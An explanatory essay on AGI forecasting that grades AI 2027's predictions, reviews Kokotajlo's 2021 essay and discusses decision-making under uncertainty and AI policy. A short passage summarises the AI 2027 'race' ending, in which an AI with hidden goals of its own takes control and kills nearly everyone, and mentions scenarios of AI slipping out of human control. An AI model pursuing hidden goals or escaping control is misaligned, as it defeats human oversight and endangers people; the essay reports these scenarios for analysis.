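Uplift, the team's term for how much AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest quantity to grade and the most important for the rest of the story. In February the team gave it a grade of only 17%. The reviewer at Second Thoughts treated this as a serious failure, and Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mostly changed their minds about where uplift *started*.

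For example, suppose the team thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.5 times a year later, but then decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift rose by 0.2, as expected, but it ended the year at 1.3, where the scenario began, so its pace would be 0%. The reply is therefore a good one about the rate of change. But AI was still helping researchers less than the team had believed, and the explosion in the scenario depends on how much it helps.

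Nobody can observe uplift directly. One METR trial found that programmers took longer with AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers an underestimate. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4 times in April 2026. These figures are for coding, which is only part of research. In the scenario, AI software research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it measures how much faster the company's models were improving, so the two aren't directly comparable.

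The prediction for task horizons at the end of 2026 looks more doubtful. A typical run of the 2025 model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The best measured horizon that spring was about four hours, so it would have to double almost five times in eight months, or about once every seven weeks. METR's tasks are also too short to measure such a horizon reliably, so the team may never be able to grade this prediction.

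### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo had written a similar story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He therefore had to ask how likely each step was given the steps before it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists some exceptions. Its author also worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* was impressed too, and Kokotajlo told her that reality had been closer to his story than he expected.

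| Event | In the 2021 essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs cost over $100 million | 2023 | By 2023 |
| AI earns enough to cover its training costs | 2023 | 2023 |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda rises | Yes | Not to the extent he predicted |

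Kokotajlo also foresaw that models would reason step by step and that companies would improve answers by using more computing power after training. These predictions concern the path of AI, which sceptics consider especially hard to forecast. His prediction of chip controls is also impressive because they depended on a political decision. He expected them about a year and a half later than they came, but few people in 2021 were predicting them at all.

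Still, this is one essay by one person, and people discuss it because it did well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on imagining AI's future, and a fairer test would grade everything the participants wrote. It also covered only five years, so it wasn't quite a long-term forecast.

The chip controls and the Diplomacy result came earlier than in his essay, whereas *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. That counts against the idea that he always expects too much too soon, though two stories are a small sample.

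### The part that nobody can grade yet

The team based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Their partial success is evidence that skilled people can forecast such trends one or two years ahead. It is weaker evidence that writing scenarios helps, because a plain trend line might have done as well. In the Persuasion Tournament, even the median of everyone's forecasts was no more accurate than a trend line.

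From 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. In Inference Magazine's summary, *AI 2027*, human researchers no longer contribute by June 2027, and by September AI has automated all AI research, which then goes 50 times as fast. The scenario's team warned that its forecasts beyond 2026 were much less certain, and that this stage could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, so a year of change could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also concede that "much of this is guesswork".

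A reader commenting at Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which life continues fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. The first can come true without the second. The reviewer similarly thought that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change would make similar predictions until AI was close to AGI. If both groups expect high revenue in 2026, high revenue isn't evidence for one view over the other.

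Lifland replied that there should be useful evidence before then, but people will have to look for it carefully. Uplift is an obvious candidate, so the poor measurements of it are a serious problem for both sides.

Kokotajlo sees the 75% pace as further support for his dates, because it implies that AI will fully automate coding in mid-2027, close to what his other methods give. But stretching the story's timetable assumes that its events will still happen in the same order and lead to one another. If AI gets good at coding but remains poor at choosing research questions, the explosion might not follow, and nobody could have foreseen that from the pace measured in 2026.

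Predictions about the results of AGI will take even longer to test. In the "race" ending, a company ignores signs that its AI has goals of its own, AIs come to run the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland told Filan he thinks a hostile AI in control would be less than 50% likely to kill all humans, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses long enough to build a safer AI and survives partly by luck.

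For the second ending, the team tried for a while to write a version in which people had much more time to make AI safe, but couldn't find political events that would plausibly give them that time. This failure shows that a hopeful person has to defend the assumption that such events could happen, though it doesn't prove that they couldn't.

### Several futures at once

Governments usually publish several scenarios together. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five versions of 2030. In one, AI disappoints. In another, it puts large numbers of people out of work, and in a third, highly capable AI may be slipping out of human control. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four simpler scenarios in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026): progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

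A set of scenarios like this doesn't commit readers to one path, and it reduces the risk that a single vivid story will dominate their thinking. But a set that covers almost every possibility is unlikely to be wrong and gives little idea of what to expect. Forecasters can fix this by putting a probability on each scenario. Someone who gives each of the OECD's four a 25% chance gets a Brier score of 0.19 whatever happens. Someone who gives one of them 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.03 if that one comes true and 0.33 if it doesn't. Forecasters would first have to agree on where "slows" ends and "continues" begins.

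Even a set of scenarios can leave out somebody's view. Critics said the Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios left out the view of sceptics. *AI 2027* has the same problem, because its two endings branch off only after AI has begun to transform AI research. Kokotajlo's team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which could have filled the gap, but Lifland told Filan the entries were less exciting than he had hoped.

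## Making decisions when the forecasts disagree

A minister who has read both *AI 2027* and its critics can't wait for the dispute to be settled before writing next year's budget. How much the dispute matters depends on what she is deciding, and for some decisions even a very poor forecast is good enough.

### When a poor forecast is enough

Suppose that AGI by 2036 would cost a country L, and that a precaution costing c would prevent the whole loss. If p is the chance of AGI by then, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs c whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth buying if

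p > c/L

(The city council's 5% threshold came from this rule, with c = $1 million and L = $20 million.)

Now let L be $100 million, and suppose that one forecaster puts p at 10% and another at 80%.

| Cost of precaution | Threshold | If p is 10% | If p is 80% | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2% | Buy | Buy | Nothing |
| $30 million | 30% | Don't buy | Buy | $10 million |

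The minister should buy the cheap precaution whichever forecaster is right. The 80% estimate could be almost forty times too high without changing her decision, so a study that settled the dispute would be worth nothing to her.

The expensive precaution is different. If she thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, her own probability is 45%, so she buys it for $30 million. If she could find out who was right first, she would buy only if it was the forecaster at 80%, and would otherwise accept an average loss of $10 million. Her expected cost would then be

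½ × $30 million + ½ × $10 million = $20 million

Knowing who is right would save her $10 million on average, so she should pay no more than that to find out. Economists call this amount the value of information.

The rule holds only if the precaution always works. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles, and if it makes the loss more likely, the precaution is not justified at any value of p.

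The rule also leaves out what else the money could buy. Suppose the minister has only $2 million left, enough for either the precaution or a flood barrier that would save $20 million on average. If the probability is 10%, the precaution saves $10 million on average, so the barrier is the better choice. At 80%, the precaution saves $80 million and is better than the barrier. Her decision now depends on which forecast she accepts, although both probabilities are far above the 2% threshold. Governments nearly always have other uses for their money, so they can ignore disagreements between forecasters less often than the simple rule implies.

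### Looking for where a plan fails

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on a model of the future, on probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a way to plan in such cases, called robust decision making. Planners look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

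The method has six steps:

1. Analysts build a computer model that can generate anything from hundreds to millions of futures by varying whatever they are unsure about.
2. They propose several plans and run them in these futures.
3. They calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it did than the best available plan for that future.
4. They have the computer search for futures in which the most promising plan has high regret.
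5. They revise the plan to cope with those futures and search again.
6. When they run out of useful revisions, they work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, using a simple model with a rich North and a poor South. A plan called No Increase required both regions to stop pollution from rising relative to economic output after 2010. The plan did well across a wide range of growth rates. The computer then searched from 500 random starting points and found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy.

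They replaced No Increase with Safety Valve, which keeps the same target but relaxes it if the cost passes 1% of a region's output. This plan could fail too. In its worst future, the economy grew fast and people were extremely sensitive to pollution, which caused waves of epidemics. But Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that a planner should switch to the best alternative only if she considers each of those 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 would then have a combined probability of about

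(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19%

This threshold has the same role as c/L. The planner only has to judge whether the chance of this particular kind of trouble is above or below about 19%, without assigning a probability to every uncertain quantity in the model.

Finally, Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to think of surprises that might make the plan fail. One was a technological breakthrough that made economies much cleaner. When they allowed for it, the required ratio fell from ten to about five, which lowers the threshold to about 12%.

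### Choosing the futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013) is an overstated title for the later RAND summary of the method by Lempert, Popper and colleagues. Someone still has to choose which futures to test, and that requires predictions.

The 2003 study counts a future as plausible if it contradicts nothing people now know. Lempert and colleagues advise including too many futures rather than too few, because a plan tested on a narrow set may fail in the future that happens. Yet they relied on a cautious population forecast to narrow their own set. They discarded more than half of the 5,000 futures they sampled because the population in 2050 fell outside the range they considered plausible, which for the South was 7 to 15 billion.

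A similar filter could ruin a study of AI. One judgement that Lempert and colleagues say can narrow the set of futures is that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the whole century. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that could raise growth to 20–30% a year. A planner who applied the 4% limit before testing plans would throw out most futures with transformative AI, and might then call a plan robust without having tested it against any of them.

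Planners can't avoid the problem by refusing to use probabilities. Suppose the minister wants to minimize her largest possible regret. If she buys the $30 million precaution and AGI doesn't arrive, her regret is $30 million. If she doesn't buy it and AGI arrives, her regret is $70 million, so she buys. In general, she will buy whenever c is less than L − c, which means whenever c/L is below 50%. Someone who put the chance of AGI at exactly 50% would make the same choices.

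Lempert and colleagues don't use this rule, partly because it can give too much weight to improbable disasters. Their method leaves the final judgement about likelihood to the people making the decision. It therefore still requires forecasts, but less precise ones than a cost-benefit calculation does.

### RAND's advice on AGI

In 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND applied similar thinking to AGI, sorting policies by how much they depend on when it arrives. Some should be worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody uses today. These include hiring technical experts into government, learning to test AI systems, tracking their capabilities, and setting up forums for international coordination.

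Other policies depend on the timeline. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense only if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state openly which timeline they are assuming and reconsider the policies as evidence comes in. They also suggest that officials use different evidence to reconsider different kinds of policy.

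| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger before it goes on sale |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Jobs and wages | When workers lose jobs or wages and productivity shift | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

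Governments have to start some of the work in the last row before people lose their jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up.

Few policies would help on every timeline. A testing institute that takes five years to build is of little use if AGI arrives in three. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they propose would not be ready in time, and conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, likewise argues that society must build the institutions to govern transformative AI before it arrives.

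Reassessing policies when indicators change works only if somebody then acts. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers in their summary, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, but later warn against treating indicators as tripwires. AI has already passed professional exams, outgrown tests designed to last for years and reached consumers extremely quickly, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They therefore see indicators mainly as a basis for regular reassessment.

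This caution is realistic, but it weakens the case for adapting later, because if governments don't respond to milestones, they may never adapt. They could write some responses into law in advance, for example by making retraining money available automatically when unemployment passes a set level. That would be harder for security, where nobody may know beforehand which capability will matter.

Sarma and colleagues also disclose that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the main drafting of their report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) warned that organisations were turning to language models for help with this kind of planning despite little evidence that the models were good at it. He was writing about much weaker models, but the forecasting record of today's models still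 covers only short-range questions.

There is also a possible conflict of interest. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but the three models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The advice could still be right, and most of it consists of arguments that readers can check for themselves, unlike a bare probability.

### Too early or too late

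If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators may have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money early, but their experts and testing laboratories will have been useful in the meantime. People who want to plan for short timelines conclude that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early.

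Sarma and colleagues set out both this argument and the case against it. Premature regulation can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over start-ups. Limits on open-source models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written rules can block defensive uses of AI. Regulation may also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Officials can easily give these costs too little weight because the costs are spread out and slow to appear, whereas a disaster is vivid and people will know whom to blame.

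The argument from asymmetry also justifies precautions against less and less likely catastrophes as the assumed loss grows. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $1 billion precaution that prevents it is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000. If the loss is infinite, as some people consider human extinction to be, any precaution with some chance of working is worth any price, and the calculation can't be used to choose between a good precaution and one that has only a tiny chance of working.

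Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, prefer to prepare society to withstand harm that nobody predicted. They set out this approach in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), borrowing a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
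- **Building capacity**, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers.
- **Direct protection**, including early warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it**, through competition, open release of models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help whatever happens with AI. That label is a little too generous, since the money could be spent on something else. They admit that spreading AI and control over it is a bet on AI being a normal technology, because doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, they recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

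The opposite approach is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or a ban on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't work for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model exposes every product that relies on it, much as the dominance of Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

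If nonproliferation makes catastrophe more likely, no forecast of when AGI will arrive could justify it. But if it doesn't, some of the damage from rejecting it may be permanent. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, whereas a government can repeal a licensing rule, though it may be slow to do so. This is a good reason to be especially cautious about releasing the most capable models.

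Some of their critics reach similar conclusions from different expectations. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first would not make AI like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because AI is so unusual that defenders shouldn't slow down while attackers speed up.

| Policy | If AGI is near | If AI develops like earlier technologies |
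|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Useful if experts arrive in time | Useful |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Useful | Useful |
| Open release of the most capable models | May make a dangerous AI impossible to contain | Gives defenders better tools and increases competition |
| Waiting for job losses before expanding support | May leave workers without help | Avoids paying for help that few people need |

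People with very different forecasts can agree on the first two policies, but not on the last two unless they settle some of their disagreement about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces the essay. The blogger Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, summarises their three objections. They argue that such interventions tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. These objections would apply even if the forecasts were accurate, so better forecasting can't settle the dispute, which is partly about what a government may do to its citizens.

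### Forecasts that change the future

Moore's law shows that a forecast can help make itself true. According to Sarma and colleagues, the American chip industry's trade association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their research and spending.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon might have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. This is plausible, but they give no data to support it. To test it, researchers would have to separate the effect of forecasts from that of successful products, since investors who looked only at AI companies' revenue might have spent just as much.

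Ideas about AGI may have influenced investment. Sempere reproduces a February 2023 post in which Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped start the race to build superintelligence despite being one of the best-known opponents of building it. But this is a single remark by one executive, and Sempere thinks Altman may have meant it to hurt. Altman also credits Yudkowsky with making people care about AGI, not with persuading them that it would arrive by a particular date.

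A forecast of disaster can make itself false by prompting people to prevent the disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and that the government acts whenever the published forecast is above 30%. No single published number can then be right, because any forecast above 30% lowers the true chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%.

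In this example, publishing 40% does more good, though it will probably make the forecasters look like alarmists. They could instead publish "40% if the government does nothing". Sempere points out that nobody can score such a forecast once the government has acted, so the forecasts that influence people most may also be the hardest to check.

### Have AGI forecasts changed decisions?

Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's and Davidson's reports, is the clearest example of a funder that took AGI forecasts seriously. But Yudkowsky and the foundation's defenders disagree about how much those forecasts changed where its money went.

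AI companies have adopted safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities instead of dates. Sarma and colleagues describe these rules as requiring stronger precautions when a model shows specific dangerous abilities. A company can follow such rules even if forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but it needs reliable tests for those abilities.

Sempere thinks AI forecasting has mostly been too far removed from decisions to be very valuable. His example is a Metaculus tournament that opened with questions about the number of research papers on language processing, the share of software and information services in the American economy, and the performance of graphics chips for their price. By contrast, someone deciding whether to found a company could look up how often new companies succeed, estimate her likely income and compare it with her salary. He finds the gap between forecasting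 and decisions odd because modern forecasting began as an attempt to improve American intelligence reports, which were directly tied to decisions.

He suggests asking whether particular lines of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its support for an organisation. The answers could affect where money goes, though he admits these questions may be harder to define and score.

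If no answer would change anyone's decision, the value of information is zero, however accurate the forecast. This is the best reason to think that money spent on AGI forecasting could be wasted. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own advice, since a government that plans to adapt may not seem to need better forecasts. They reply that it still has to know what to watch, when to revisit a policy and whether a higher test score reflects a real gain. This is a good argument for paying for independent tests of AI systems, but a weaker one for another survey asking when AGI will arrive.

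Sempere also thinks that forecasters often work too superficially. Forecasting websites generally pay them badly or not at all, so most do it as a hobby and spend little time on each question. In his experience, forecasters have often been more useful when they studied a subject in depth and wrote a report that included predictions. This costs more per question but can be worthwhile if the answer matters. For the minister considering the $30 million precaution, a $1 million study would pay for itself if it had more than a one in ten chance of showing which forecaster was right.
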